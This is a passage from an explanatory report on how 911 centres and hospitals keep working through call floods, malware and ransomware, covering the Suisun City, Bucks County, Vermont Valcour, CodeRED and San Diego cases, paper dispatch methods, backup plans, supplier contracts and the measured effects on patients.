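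| Dropping silent calls | Clears dead air | Shuts out some deaf callers and people in hiding; fails against recorded speech |
| Switching off a mobile cell | Ends a flood from one area | Everyone there who relies on that cell loses service |
| Finding and collecting the phones | Removes the source | Takes 30 minutes to 30 hours per phone, and over a week for most of 6,000 |
| Lines reserved for landline callers | Keeps a way in that mobile floods can't fill | Can stand idle while mobile callers hear a busy signal; most homes have no landline |

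The limit inside the phone did best in the simulation because it protects the network as well as the call centre, but call centres do not control it.

The longest-running argument is over whether carriers must pass on 911 calls from phones with no subscription. In 2015 the FCC proposed ending that requirement. The percentages strongly supported the proposal. In one month of 2008, North Carolina's centres received 159,129 calls from such phones, and only about 9% were real emergencies. In Tennessee, only 188 of more than 10,000 were. An Illinois county warned that a group could use these phones to jam 911. NENA had wanted to keep the rule but had already changed its position in 2013, saying the rule did more harm than good.

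But 9% of North Carolina's calls is nearly 15,000 emergencies in a month. Toone reports in *911 community, others provide input in FCC proceeding on non-service-initialized (NSI) devices* that emergency-calling groups disagreed over the proposal to drop the rule, and gives victims of domestic violence as an example of the people it protects. Some of those callers could have found another phone, but nobody knows how many. The FCC said in 2002 that carriers may block a particular handset if a call centre asks, but public safety groups complained that carriers cited technical and legal concerns and refused. Blocking individual handsets would cut off far fewer real callers than dropping the rule, so it seems the better change to push for.

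Screening has a similar trade-off. Suppose an automatic filter stops 95% of false calls but also turns away 2% of real callers. In the Erlang example's flooded five-person centre, the filter would cut the share of real callers who fail to get through from 77% to about 4%, half of them turned away by the filter itself. On an ordinary day, the same filter would turn away 2% of callers at a centre that otherwise blocks 0.06%. Applied to all 240 million US calls a year, that is 4.8 million calls. The filter should therefore stay off until a flood starts, and it should send doubtful callers to a slower queue rather than hang up on them. If synthetic voices got half the false calls past the filter during a flood, about 60% of real callers would still fail to get through.

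Reserved lines don't have this weakness, because nobody has to judge whether a caller is real. In the North Carolina simulation, the share of landline callers who gave up stopped rising after about 25,000 hijacked phones, while mobile callers kept faring worse. Hays County's backup line did a similar job. A published ten-digit number that rings on separate equipment would too, at least until attackers start dialling it.

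## Suisun City, 2026: dispatching without the city's network

Malware on an emergency call centre's network can disable the software staff use to send help while calls still arrive, unlike a flood of false calls, which fills the lines but leaves the equipment running. This happened in August 2026 in Suisun City, a small city in Solano County, north-east of San Francisco. Its dispatchers kept answering 911 calls by moving to another building.

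### The move to Fairfield

Malware infected Suisun City's systems at about 5:45 a.m. on Friday 7 August, according to *Cybersecurity Incident Updates* (2026), the city's dated log for residents. The malware affected 911 routing, police and fire dispatch, records and ordinary city services. The city shut down its entire network to contain it and preserve evidence for a federal investigation. A city spokesman, Michael Elm, said in KQED's *Suisun City Declares State of Emergency After Cyberattack* that the network shuts down automatically when it detects an intruder. The city probably chose to keep everything off after the automatic shutdown.

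By 8 p.m. that day, when the city published its *Statement on Cybersecurity Incident* (2026), its dispatchers were taking calls through the Solano County sheriff's dispatch centre. They physically moved to the centre, in neighbouring Fairfield. Police chief Aaron Roth said in KTVU's *Suisun City cyberattack forces closure of City Hall, 911 re-routing* that they were answering 911 from there and sending the city's own police officers and firefighters as usual.

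City Hall reopened in stages, from the water-bill counter on 18 August to all departments on 22 September. That day, 46 days after the infection, the city wrote that dispatchers would continue to take 911 calls through the county centre and gave no date for their return, although the headline of Jones (2026), *Suisun City returns to regular operations weeks after disruptive malware attack*, suggests that the emergency was over. CBS News' *Suisun City fully reopens City Hall weeks after malware incident* reports that the mayor, Alma Hernandez, said restoring the whole network might take several months. The arrangement in Fairfield probably made this slow recovery tolerable, because the city didn't have to hurry its dispatchers back onto a network it was still checking.

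Residents could still apply for permits and request public records online because those portals ran outside the city's network. Dispatch depended on that network and went down with it. If the dispatch room had had its own isolated network, the city could have switched off City Hall's computers without moving anyone, provided the malware hadn't already reached the dispatch room.

Dispatchers need the internet for some of their work, though, which makes full separation difficult. *Malware Attacks*, a case study from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an infection at a regional emergency centre in 2019. A call-taker searching the web for a suspect's address for the police clicked a link that downloaded a virus. A separate computer for web searches, with no connection to the dispatch system, would have contained the virus.

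### Was 911 ever offline?

News reports disagreed about whether the attack took 911 offline. Local News Matters' *Cyberattack shuts down Suisun City computer systems, including 911 operations* reported that 911 operations went down with the city's other systems. SC Media's *Suisun City, Calif. grapples with cyber incident amid rise in attacks* (2026) listed 911 call routing among the disrupted services. Asked about the conflict in KQED's *How Prepared Are We for Cyberattacks on Cities, Water Systems?* (2026), Hernandez said the system "was not offline" because calls went to the county. Elm said dispatchers had never lost the ability to answer 911 calls, although some of their software was unusable.

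Most of the disagreement is about what "911" means. The city's own dispatch room was out of use for at least 46 days, but people who dialled 911 reached a dispatcher in Fairfield. A resident who saw only the headline could have wrongly concluded that dialling 911 was pointless, which might have been dangerous.

The first hours are less certain. The city reported that calls were going to Fairfield by 8 p.m., more than 14 hours after the infection, but not when this began. When Oakland's centre failed two months later, about 75 minutes passed before its calls went to the county sheriff's dispatchers. If Suisun City had a similar gap, early callers may have reached dispatchers who could talk to them but had no software, or some calls may have failed without anyone noticing. Elm's statement makes failed calls unlikely, but it comes from the city, and the Optus case showed that an organisation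 can be wrong for hours about which emergency calls are getting through. Callers probably never lost 911 service, but call records from the state's 911 network would be needed to settle the matter.

### Nine days on paper in Bucks County

Bucks County, north of Philadelphia, lost its computer-aided dispatch (CAD) software on 21 January 2024. Its dispatchers stayed where they were, wrote down each call by hand and read the details to crews over the radio (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). The county later named the ransomware gang Akira as the likely attacker.

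Core functions came back on 30 January. The county said it had never lost the ability to take 911 calls, according to *Bucks County Restores Partial Functionality To Computer-Aided Dispatch System* (2024). Firefighters' alert apps, fire station printers and vehicle computers still weren't working, so for some crews the outage lasted longer than nine days. The county refused to negotiate and paid no ransom, and Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the county restored the system with the help of its own backups.

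Officials also said that no calls were missed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bucks County’s 911 computer system partially restored after ransomware attack* (2024). This is good evidence that people could get through, but not that crews reached them as quickly as usual. A centre working on paper would be expected to take longer to get crews to callers.

The phones kept working in January, but a month earlier, on 21 December, Bucks County's 911 system had technical problems for more than two hours, Insurance Journal also reported. Dispatchers can use paper when their software fails, but they still need working phone lines to take calls.

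### How paper dispatch works

Centres differ in the details, but the method usually goes like this:

1. The call-taker fills in a numbered card with the time, the address, a number to ring back, what has happened and how urgent it is. The address comes first, so that a crew can still go if the line drops.
2. A runner carries the card to the radio dispatcher. In a small centre one person may do both jobs, and then there is nothing to carry.
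3. The dispatcher checks the unit board, usually a whiteboard with a magnet for each crew. The magnets sit under headings such as "free", "on the way", "at the scene" and "at hospital".
4. The dispatcher picks a crew and reads out the address by radio. The crew repeats it back, because a misheard house number is an easy mistake to make. The dispatcher writes the time on the card and moves the magnet.
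5. The crew radios again on arrival and when it is free, and the dispatcher updates the card and the board each time.
6. When the software is working again, staff type in the cards with their handwritten times. Courts, hospitals and the centre's own managers may need the records, and the card numbers show whether any are missing.

When ransomware hit Dallas in May 2023, staff similarly wrote calls down and dispatched them by radio, according to Police Magazine's *Dallas Police “Significantly Impacted” by Ransomware Attack* (2023). Hospitals make a similar switch under their downtime procedures.

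Paper doesn't replace everything the software did. CAD normally receives the caller's number and location with the call and puts them on a map. If the phone equipment still displays them, the call-taker can copy them onto the card. If it doesn't, the caller has to supply them. Paso Robles Daily News' *County 911 service restored after outage* describes a fault in California's 911 system that left San Luis Obispo County dispatchers with calls but no automatic number or location. Most callers can give an address, but someone who is choking, lost or hiding from an attacker may not be able to, and for them the automatic location is the most serious loss.

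Without CAD, dispatchers also lose address history, which can show that police found a gun at a house last year or that a patient there uses oxygen. Crews dispatched on paper know only what the caller mentions. Bucks County also lost access to state and federal police databases, and people involved in the response said that information reached officers late. After a September 2022 attack on Suffolk County, New York, officers had to radio state or highway police for background checks, according to Police Magazine (2022).

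Crew tracking becomes less reliable. CAD lets the dispatcher follow vehicles by satellite position and choose the closest, while a whiteboard shows only what crews last reported by radio. If a crew forgets to report that it is free, its magnet stays under "at the scene" and the dispatcher sends someone from further away. CAD also sorts waiting calls by priority, which whoever is holding the cards must do by hand when the system is down.

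### Paper needs more people

Writing by hand also takes longer, and the effect depends on how busy the centre is. The Erlang B formula, used earlier for floods of false calls, gives a rough estimate. Suppose five call-takers receive 60 genuine calls an hour on a busy evening. If each call takes two minutes, the load is 2 erlangs and about 4% of callers get a busy signal. If paper doubles the time to four minutes, the load is 4 erlangs and about 20% do. The doubling is an assumption, and a well-practised team might lose much less time. On a quiet night with 20 calls an hour, the same doubling raises the share of callers who get a busy signal only from 0.06% to about 0.9%. A centre could therefore use paper for days without obvious trouble, then leave many callers with a busy signal during a storm.

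Extra staff help a great deal. Suffolk County was still using pen and paper almost two weeks after its attack, and the New York City police lent it five call operators per shift. In the example above, five more call-takers would cut the share of calls blocked on the busy evening from 20% to about 0.5%. The benefit in Suffolk was presumably smaller because its centre is much larger, but the loan was still the right kind of help, and it required no connection between the two organisations' computers.

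Radio can become the next bottleneck. CAD sends job details silently to many vehicles at once, but only one person can usefully talk on a radio channel at a time. If each incident takes two minutes of airtime from dispatch to the final "free" message, 30 incidents an hour fill one channel, however many people are answering phones. A centre that expects to work on paper needs spare channels and people to run them.

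### What eight officials said about their plans

Bucks County's dispatchers managed the switch. In *Over-reliant and underprepared*, published in October, Connor, Crooks and Shandler (2026) of the Georgia Institute of Technology looked at how ready other agencies are. They interviewed eight senior officials from six states. Three worked for fire departments, three for ambulance services and two for emergency management offices. Their agencies served between about 200,000 and 10 million people.

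Most interviews lasted about an hour. The researchers first asked officials about their agency's technology, plans and past failures. They then asked how the officials would respond to an imaginary terrorist attack in which false reports of shootings draw crews away, a flood of calls blocks 911, attackers strike three places at once, and a jammer disrupts the radios.

All eight agencies had some kind of plan to keep their service going. Seven said they were used to working without in-vehicle computers or digital dispatch, and six said their dispatchers could switch to pen and paper. Only one had trained for a technical failure during an incident, in an exercise that combined a cyberattack with a brush fire. Four had discussed some kind of worst case, and two of those had turned the discussion into formal procedures. One official said they had asked colleagues where their plan to muddle through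 was written down.

Officials from three agencies said newer staff had never learned the methods used before computers, and those who knew them were retiring. One of the officials, who had been through a ransomware attack on dispatch software, doubted that any current dispatcher had worked with the old card system and said paper was "somewhat foreign to them".

Connor and colleagues tried to recruit one agency from each of four branches in 28 cities, or as many as 112 agencies, and got eight interviews. The police contacts who replied were reluctant to discuss operations. None of the eight officials worked for a separate 911 centre, so the statement that dispatchers can switch to paper comes mostly from people who wouldn't be doing it. All eight agencies were in the South or West, and most served large urban areas. Officials who agree to an hour's interview on preparedness may also be better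 prepared than those who don't. If so, practice elsewhere is even rarer than one agency in eight, but eight interviews are too few to establish a national rate. They conclude that the interviews can't show whether the emergency services as a whole are ready.

Connor and colleagues rate ransomware on dispatch software as only moderately severe because agencies usually have workarounds. But the main workaround is paper, and their own interviews suggest that each year fewer people know how to dispatch that way. The rating is reasonable for 2024, when Bucks County coped for nine days, but it will be less so in ten years if nobody practises.

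### PACE plans

Four of the eight agencies had a PACE plan, which lists four ways to communicate: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. Staff use the best one that works and move down the list when it fails. The table shows an illustrative plan for sending a crew to an address.

| Level | Method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Dispatch software sends the job to the crew's vehicle | The centre's network, the software and a mobile data connection |
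| Alternate | The centre's own dispatchers work from a neighbouring centre | Free desks there, rerouted calls and a radio link to the crews |
| Contingency | Paper cards and voice radio in the centre's own building | Phones, radio, power and staff who have practised |
| Emergency | Crews wait at agreed places or patrol, and people go to fire stations | Crews who know the plan without being told |

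A plan like this works better the less its levels have in common. If the alternate is a second computer on the same network, a shutdown like Suisun City's removes the first two levels together. The right-hand column is therefore the important one, and a useful check is to cross out one item in it, such as the city network, and count the levels left.

The plan also has to specify who orders the switch and when. Without a set limit, staff tend to wait for the software to come back. With a rule such as "if screens are frozen for five minutes, the shift supervisor starts the cards", nobody has to make that decision during the outage. Even where moving to a neighbouring centre is the better option, dispatchers need time to drive there, so calls have to be handled on paper until they arrive.

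The officials disagreed about how much to write down. One wanted a book of procedures that any crew could pull off the wall. Others treated their procedures as loose guidance and relied on the experience of people on the spot. Experience may well matter more in an unusual attack, since no book will match the event. The case for a book is stronger for paper dispatch, because the cards, the board and the wording on the radio are the same every time, and the system fails if each person improvises a version.

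Training does seem to help. CISA reports that dispatchers in Butler County switched to paper and charts after a cyberattack, and credits their earlier training. The agency uses the case to promote such training, so its description of the switch as seamless may be exaggerated. The main objection to training is the time it takes. One official pointed out that a department handling 35,000 calls a year has little room for "this other giant project". A centre can save some of that time by practising while its software is down for maintenance. If every shift works one of those periods on paper, new staff learn the method from colleagues who still remember it.

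### When the neighbours are down too

Help from a neighbouring centre worked for Suisun City partly because the city sent its own people, who knew the streets and the crews. This also meant Solano County didn't have to answer Suisun City's calls with its existing staff. Montgomery County, in another of CISA's examples, had a backup plan with agreements that let it reroute calls to neighbouring jurisdictions.

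A neighbouring dispatch centre is currently unlikely to be down by coincidence when it is needed. The Public Safety Threat Alliance, which tracks attacks on emergency services, counted nine ransomware attacks on dispatch software in 2023 and 18 in 2024, according to Connor and colleagues. If all 18 hit different American centres, of which there are about 6,000, and each outage lasted nine days, as in Bucks County, the chance that a particular neighbour was down on a given day would be 18/6,000 × 9/365, or about one in 13,500. With 46-day outages it would still be only about one in 2,600.

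That calculation treats the outages as independent, but neighbours may buy the same software, depend on the same county technology department or use the same state 911 network. Half of the officials in the Georgia Tech study said that a single ransomware attack on a supplier of staffing software had affected their agencies, which were spread over several states. Staffing software is less urgent than dispatch software, and four agencies are a small sample. But if an attack on a dispatch supplier spread in the same way, the chance that a neighbour was down too would be closer to one in two than one in 13,500. Vermont's 2026 outage, in which one supplier's dispatch software went offline, is an example of this dependence.

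Neighbouring 911 centres have already lost service together for other reasons. In August 2024, a flood of robocalls in Texas disrupted the Marble Falls, Burnet County and Llano County centres for more than five hours (Dissent, 2024, *Cyberattack disrupts 911 service*).

Capacity runs out quickly in such a case. Suppose four neighbouring centres each have five call-takers and receive 20 two-minute calls an hour. If one fails and another takes its calls, the second centre blocks about 0.9% of callers. If three fail and the fourth takes all the calls, it blocks about 8%. If that centre is also working on paper and each call takes four minutes, it blocks about 31%. Call-takers from the failed centres could reduce those figures, but only if there are enough desks, headsets and radio consoles for them. Fairfield had to find room for one small city's dispatchers, and few centres could make room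 for those of three centres at once.

A second partner further away would help, especially one that uses different software and a different network. Calls can go to a distant centre almost as easily as to a near one, but radio has a limited range and distant call-takers don't know the area, so the work could be split. The distant centre would answer, take the address and phone it through to local dispatchers, who would send crews by radio using cards and a board. Each call would take longer, but local staff would be free to run the radio. The centres would need to practise this together, and the numbers they use to call each other would have to work without the 911 network.

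Neighbours can also warn each other. Bucks County told local, state and federal partners that Akira was involved so that they could check their own systems. Such a warning helps only if it arrives before the attackers do. A gang that attacks its targets one at a time leaves neighbours days to act, but one with an automated exploit could reach a whole county in a night.

If every centre in reach is down and the radios fail too, crews are left with the last line of the PACE plan. One official in the Georgia Tech study had been through a natural disaster that knocked out most communication devices. Crews there "just went out, found people, and rescued them". That can save people stranded outdoors after a disaster, but a crew on patrol can't know that someone has collapsed at home.

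## Vermont, 2026: one supplier's dispatch software goes offline

Suisun City could move its dispatchers to Fairfield because the neighbouring centre was still working, but in Vermont most neighbours use the same software. That software, Valcour, is run over the internet by the California company CrossWind Technologies. It handles dispatch and records for nearly all the state's police agencies and supports many fire and ambulance services, according to DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026). Late on Monday 16 November 2026, CrossWind warned the state of a potential security incident. By the next morning Valcour was offline for all these agencies and services.

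*Vermont officials take police dispatch and records system offline* (Flavin, 2026) dates the shutdown to Monday night. Andrea DeLaBruere, the state's chief information officer, later said it happened on Tuesday morning, according to *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage* (Solsaa, 2026). The later time is probably right, and it would have given any intruder in the system extra hours to copy records.

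### What is known about the threat

Vermont has confirmed a warning and a precautionary shutdown, but not a break-in. CrossWind investigated its own platform while the state isolated and examined the systems connected to it. By 19 November, officials had not said whether anyone had got in, or whether ransomware or data theft was involved. *A week of tech disruptions explained — sorta* (Flavin, 2026) reports that the FBI had joined the investigation by then. The FBI's involvement means officials took the warning seriously, but it doesn't establish what happened.

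Microsoft, several banks and a New Hampshire hospital also had failures around that time, but officials saw no sign of a connection. A computer science professor at the University of Vermont suggested that such outages may reflect a wider change, in which AI helps companies find hidden bugs faster. This was a general remark, not evidence that AI played any part in the Valcour case. If the professor is right, though, suppliers will send more warnings like CrossWind's, some of them about flaws that nobody has exploited. Each time, dispatch centers will have to choose between running a system that may be unsafe and sending dispatchers back to paper.

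### What worked and what was lost

People could still call 911, and officials said emergency responses were unaffected. Police departments' ordinary phone lines, the state's criminal history records and the national crime databases also worked. Officers could therefore still check a name for warrants, which Bucks County's officers had found harder in 2024. These services kept working because they didn't run on Valcour.

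Dispatchers lost the shared record of each incident, from the first call to the closing of the case. In Windham County they used paper, radio and phone, which Sheriff Mark Anderson called less efficient. Burlington, South Burlington and Williston lost their online crime-reporting pages. Some police agencies went back to older backup systems.

Officers in Brattleboro recorded incidents by hand. Their chief, Jeremy Evans, told Solsaa that the outage didn't slow responses, but that officers arrived knowing less about the people and the place, which could make the job more dangerous. He gave no figures, but his judgement is plausible for a small department on an ordinary day, when staff can usually keep up with the calls on paper.

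The outage was still going on when Solsaa's article appeared on 4 December, 17 days after the shutdown, and the Valley News reprinted it on 6 December with no sign that Valcour was back. DeLaBruere hoped to have a short-term digital system by the end of the year and to train staff on it in January. Even if the state meets the year-end date, its agencies will have spent about 45 days without their shared system, roughly as long as Suisun City's dispatch room was out of use.

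### Why the state looked back to its old system

One stopgap under consideration was the software Valcour had replaced. For the state police and many other agencies, this was Spillman, a Motorola product the state had used since 1991.

Buying a new system would take much longer. The state asked for bids to replace Spillman in September 2019, chose CrossWind a year later and went live in September 2021. An old system also has a layout that some staff remember.

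Vermont had dealt with failing dispatch software before. VTDigger (2021) reported that the state added 23 agencies to Valcour on a Sunday in September 2021, and by Monday the system was so slow that dispatchers struggled to enter information. CrossWind couldn't fix the speed by Tuesday, so the Department of Public Safety went back to Spillman that week. The head of the state police had asked troopers to hold off on proactive work such as traffic stops, and deputies in Grand Isle County used paper, according to American Police Beat's *Vermont shuts down new dispatch and records system after it crashes* (2021).

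Returning to Spillman was easy in 2021 because it was still running, staff had used it the week before, and its records were only days out of date. About half of Vermont's public safety agencies were already on Valcour, and the slowdown didn't affect them. By 2026 nearly every police agency had moved to Valcour. Officers hired in between may never have seen Spillman, which is presumably why the plan requires a month of training.

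The records are a harder problem. Rowe, Huntley and Streeter (2021), in *Independent Review for the ADS and DPS CAD/RMS*, a consultants' report that state law required before the purchase, noted that the old records would not be moved into Valcour. They warned that officers need this history, for example to know that a house is dangerous. If the state kept the old data, Spillman would have the warnings from before the switch, but none from the years since unless someone can get the newer records out of Valcour.

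The review put the annual cost of the state's existing systems at about $497,000 and the first-year Valcour subscription at $850,000. Keeping all the old systems ready as a backup would have added up to 58% to the subscription cost. A smaller backup, with a call log, a list of crews and a read-only copy of address warnings, should cost much less.

An old fallback system also collects known flaws if nobody patches it, and AI makes those flaws easier to exploit. It is therefore safest on a few computers with no outside connection, which staff switch on for drills and real outages. Patrol cars couldn't connect to it, but dispatchers could still look up the details and read them out over the radio.

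### CodeRED, November 2025

A year before the Valcour warning, a confirmed attack took down another shared service, CodeRED. Cities, counties and police agencies across the United States use it to phone, text or email residents about evacuations, severe weather and missing people. Its owner, the security company Crisis24, told customers in November 2025 that a criminal group had damaged the platform and stolen data from it. The ransomware gang INC Ransom claimed responsibility and said it had broken in on 1 November and encrypted the files on 10 November.

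The stolen data included residents' names, home and email addresses, phone numbers and account passwords. Screenshots from the gang appeared to show passwords stored as readable text. Because the theft also put email and bank accounts with the same password at risk, local governments had to tell residents to change it everywhere they used it.

Crisis24 retired the damaged platform and moved customers to a new one it had been building separately. The backup it used for the move dated from 31 March 2025, more than seven months before the encryption. Anyone who had signed up since then was missing from the restored list, and anyone who had moved since then might get alerts for their old address. Like the missing calls at Optus, this was a silent failure, because those residents would have no reason to suspect a problem until a warning failed to arrive.

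In the meantime, many places posted warnings on social media, and some planned to send officers door to door. The strongest substitute was the federal Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which can push a message to almost every mobile phone in a chosen area without anyone signing up. It is in some ways better than CodeRED for a wildfire or a flood, since most residents never register for a local service. However, it doesn't ring landlines, and it is poorly suited to telling one street about a burst water main. Agencies also need approved software to send the alerts, so one that had relied on CodeRED for this too would have had to ask its state or a neighbour to send them.

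The sheriff's office in Douglas County, Colorado, ended its contract for the CodeRED alerting service. Leaving was simpler there than it would be in Vermont, because a county can run two alerting services side by side and residents can sign up again. A dispatch system holds years of case records that the public can't re-enter.

### Why small agencies share a supplier

Vermont had good reasons to put its agencies on one system. According to the Vermont Department of Public Safety, the Hartford, Norwich and Windsor departments, planned for a later stage of the 2021 rollout, had about 58 users in total. Agencies that small can't employ a security engineer or monitor their servers overnight. A supplier can do both for all its customers, and it can patch every agency in one night instead of waiting for dozens of part-time administrators to update separate installations.

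Sharing also lets officers see other towns' reports and lets the state analyse the combined data, which the Vermont Department of Public Safety's *Valcour CAD RMS Project FAQs* give as one of the reasons for sharing. Small agencies paid little because the state covered licences, development and basic training, according to the department's *Valcour CAD/RMS Monthly Update* (2021).

Rowe and colleagues estimated that it would cost about $5.5 million over five years, including setup, compared with $2.7 million for the existing systems. The true gap was probably smaller, because the $2.7 million didn't include agencies with other software. They still thought the benefits outweighed the cost, mainly for safety, data sharing and the time that state technicians would save.

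Suppose 50 agencies each run their own software, and each has a 4% chance a year of an attack that takes its software down for 15 days. The state should expect two such outages a year on average, but when one agency's software is down, the chance that a particular neighbour's is down on the same day is 0.04 × 15/365, or about one in 600.

If all 50 agencies move to one supplier, whose better security cuts the chance of an outage to 1% a year, each agency's risk falls by three-quarters and the expected number of agency outages drops from two a year to one every two years. But all 50 would go down together, so when one agency is down, the chance that its neighbour is down too rises from one in 600 to 100%.

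These percentages are invented, and the supplier's 1% is the most open to dispute. A supplier with hundreds of customers is a more attractive target than a town police department, and if its risk rises to 4%, the agencies still lose service together but no longer lose it less often. Fifty separate installations are also less independent than they look if they all run the same commercial product, because one exploit works on every copy and AI makes it less work to try them all. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 hit separately owned computers around the world because they ran the same security software.

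A shared service is probably the better choice for small agencies, provided that the fallback is different software from a different supplier. Vermont's review paid little attention to the fallback. It judged CrossWind's recovery plan adequate because the plan was specific and the state was satisfied with its targets for restoring service and data. The plan relied on a main site and a mirror site. A mirror helps if a building burns down or loses power, but it runs the same software and can copy an intruder's changes, so a security threat can close both sites. The review's 14 listed risks included the schedule, the training plan and the makeup of the project team, but not an attack on CrossWind or the loss of Valcour by every agency at once.

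Vermont's town clerks had already faced the same problem with land records. On 26 December 2022, a cyberattack took down the Cott Systems land records service that many towns used, and clerks were still waiting for it more than a week later, according to VTDigger's *Cyberattack takes down land records management system used by many Vermont towns* (2023). Towns went back to systems they had used years before, with the paper documents in their offices as a backup.

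### What to put in the contract

An agency has the most influence over a supplier before it signs. The terms that would have helped in these cases are fairly ordinary:

- The supplier sends each agency a copy of its data every night, in a format that opens without the supplier's software. An agency with such a copy loses a day of records at worst, while CodeRED's customers lost seven months. Rowe and colleagues found that CrossWind's proposal didn't describe how to export data from Valcour, and advised the state to check.
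- Either side can disconnect at once on suspicion, without waiting for proof or paying a penalty. Contracts often fine suppliers for time offline, which gives a supplier a reason to delay a warning. A precautionary shutdown should be exempt for the first few days.
- The supplier gives warnings by phone to a number that somebody answers at night. When Vermont's 911 system failed in November 2014, a supplier emailed key staff on the Friday after Thanksgiving and few were checking their work email, as Route Fifty's *Vermont’s E911 System Outage Exposes Big Operational Flaws* (2014) describes. CrossWind's warning in 2026 did reach the state the same night.
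- The agency tests its exit every year. Staff load the latest copy into the fallback system, run a shift on it and record how long the switch took. The consultants suggested holding back part of each payment until CrossWind had delivered the work, and the same method would suit this test.
- After an incident, the supplier tells customers what an intruder reached, by a fixed date, and lets them see the evidence. Without that, an agency can't tell its officers whether their reports, or the names of the people who talked to them, are in someone else's hands.

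A town with a dozen officers couldn't get most of these terms from a national company, but Vermont could because it was buying for nearly everyone. It did negotiate new service terms with CrossWind before signing. Buyers are most likely to drop the exit test, because it takes staff time every year and seems pointless until the software goes offline. But it is the only term that would show in advance whether an officer hired after 2021 can use the old system.

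## San Diego, 2021: what an attack on hospitals does to patients nearby

When Vermont's dispatch software went offline, the affected agencies did the extra work themselves, but an attack on a hospital passes much of the work to its neighbours because ambulances have to take its patients elsewhere. On the evening of 1 May 2021, ransomware infected a group of four hospitals in San Diego County, California, with more than 1,300 beds between them. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds* (2024) identifies the group as Scripps Health. The hospitals lost their electronic records and imaging systems, staff went back to paper, and ambulances went to other hospitals. The disruption lasted four weeks.

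The ransomware did not infect two hospitals run by the University of California, San Diego, each less than a mile from a Scripps hospital. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,857 visits to these two hospitals' emergency departments in three 28-day periods: before the attack, during it and after Scripps had recovered. The researchers work for the university and used its records.

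| At the two uninfected hospitals | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals, 28-day total | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Median time in the department before admission | 10 h 14 min | 13 h 42 min | 11 h 20 min |
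| Stroke alerts | 59 | 103 | 65 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time from arrival to brain scan | 19 min | 18 min | 20 min |

The paper labels the ambulance and walk-out figures as averages with standard deviations, but they only make sense as totals with percentages. For example, 158 is 2.6% of the 6,114 visits in the first period.

Ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, or about 22 a day. Scripps normally handled about a quarter of the county's hospital stays. If it had closed completely and its patients had spread evenly, each of the other hospitals would have received a third more patients than usual, so a 35% rise is about what one would expect.

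Some of the rise probably had other causes. There was no comparison region, the spring of 2021 was an unusual time for hospitals, and visits were still higher in the four weeks after the attack than before it. Compared with the average of the periods before and after the attack, ambulance arrivals rose 29%, and patients leaving unseen rose 72% rather than 128%. But this comparison may understate the attack's effect, because some of the later visits could have been for care that Scripps patients had put off in May.

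Patients who spoke to a triage nurse but left before seeing a doctor made up 5.1% of visits during the attack, about twice the usual share. Dameff and colleagues don't report what became of them. A quarter of patients waited at least 89 minutes for a room during the attack, compared with at least 62 minutes before it.

Stroke care held up much better. The two hospitals treated more than twice as many confirmed strokes as in April and scanned patients just as quickly. Staff seem to have prioritized the most urgent patients while everyone else waited longer. However, these times start when patients arrive at the hospital, so they leave out any extra time in the ambulance.

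Fierce Healthcare describes a study of state data from across California that also found more emergency visits at hospitals near an attacked one. Christopher Longhurst, a senior doctor at UC San Diego and one of Dameff's co-authors, told Michigan Public (2023) that the San Diego numbers matched what the staff had experienced.

### Cardiac arrests at the same two hospitals

The same research group then studied cardiac arrests. *Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes* (Pham, Loo and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 before the attack, 38 during it and 19 after it. From four years of earlier data, the group forecast 27 for May 2021, with a plausible range of 17 to 37, but the actual number was 41.

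Cardiac arrests outside hospital rose by 15% across the county, from 225 to 258, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The number of these patients reaching the two university hospitals more than doubled, from 10 to 22, and most of the extra patients had probably been diverted from other hospitals.

Among patients who arrived after a cardiac arrest outside hospital, four of 10 survived with good brain function before the attack, one of 22 during it, and five of 12 afterwards. At the pre-attack rate, about nine of the 22 would have recovered well.

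The numbers of patients are so small that the true rate behind one in 22 could be anywhere from near zero to about 23%, and the rate behind four in ten could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. A gap this large would appear by chance only about one time in 40, so it is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't show what caused the deaths. Doctors restarted the heart in 12 of the 22 patients, a share not clearly different from before the attack, so most of the difference in outcomes arose after that point.

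Pham and colleagues suggest two explanations, longer ambulance journeys and overcrowded hospitals. The average number of intensive care patients rose from about 67 to 77, and the number of admitted patients stuck in the emergency department rose from about 15 to 25. The researchers lacked complete data on journey times, how long each heart had been stopped and whether a bystander had given CPR. During the attack, 21% of patients had a heart rhythm that responds to an electric shock, compared with 33% before. Such rhythms fade within minutes, so the drop would fit longer delays, but it would also fit a month of sicker patients.

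### Deaths in the Medicare records

A much larger study, *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), tested whether attacks kill patients inside the attacked hospitals. It linked a database of ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 to claims from Medicare, the US federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. According to the working paper version (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay), 74 attacks hit 163 hospitals in that period.

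Patients with long stays are sicker and more likely to be in hospital on any given day, so comparing patients who were in hospital on the day of an attack with those who had already gone home would be misleading. The researchers therefore measured the same difference between the two groups at similar hospitals in the same state that hadn't been attacked. They left out the attacked hospital's own region so that diverted patients wouldn't distort the comparison.

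At the unattacked hospitals, patients in hospital on the date of the attack were 2.8 percentage points more likely to die there than patients discharged in the previous five weeks. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was about 4.0 points. Subtracting the first gap from the second, a method called difference-in-differences, gives an estimated attack effect of 1.2 points.

After adjusting for age, illness and type of treatment, Neprash and colleagues estimate an increase of 1.27 percentage points on an average death rate of 3.7%, a relative increase of 34%. A second comparison, with hospitals that were attacked later, gives 1.40 points, or 38%. These estimates amount to roughly one extra death for every 70 to 80 Medicare patients in hospital when the attack began.

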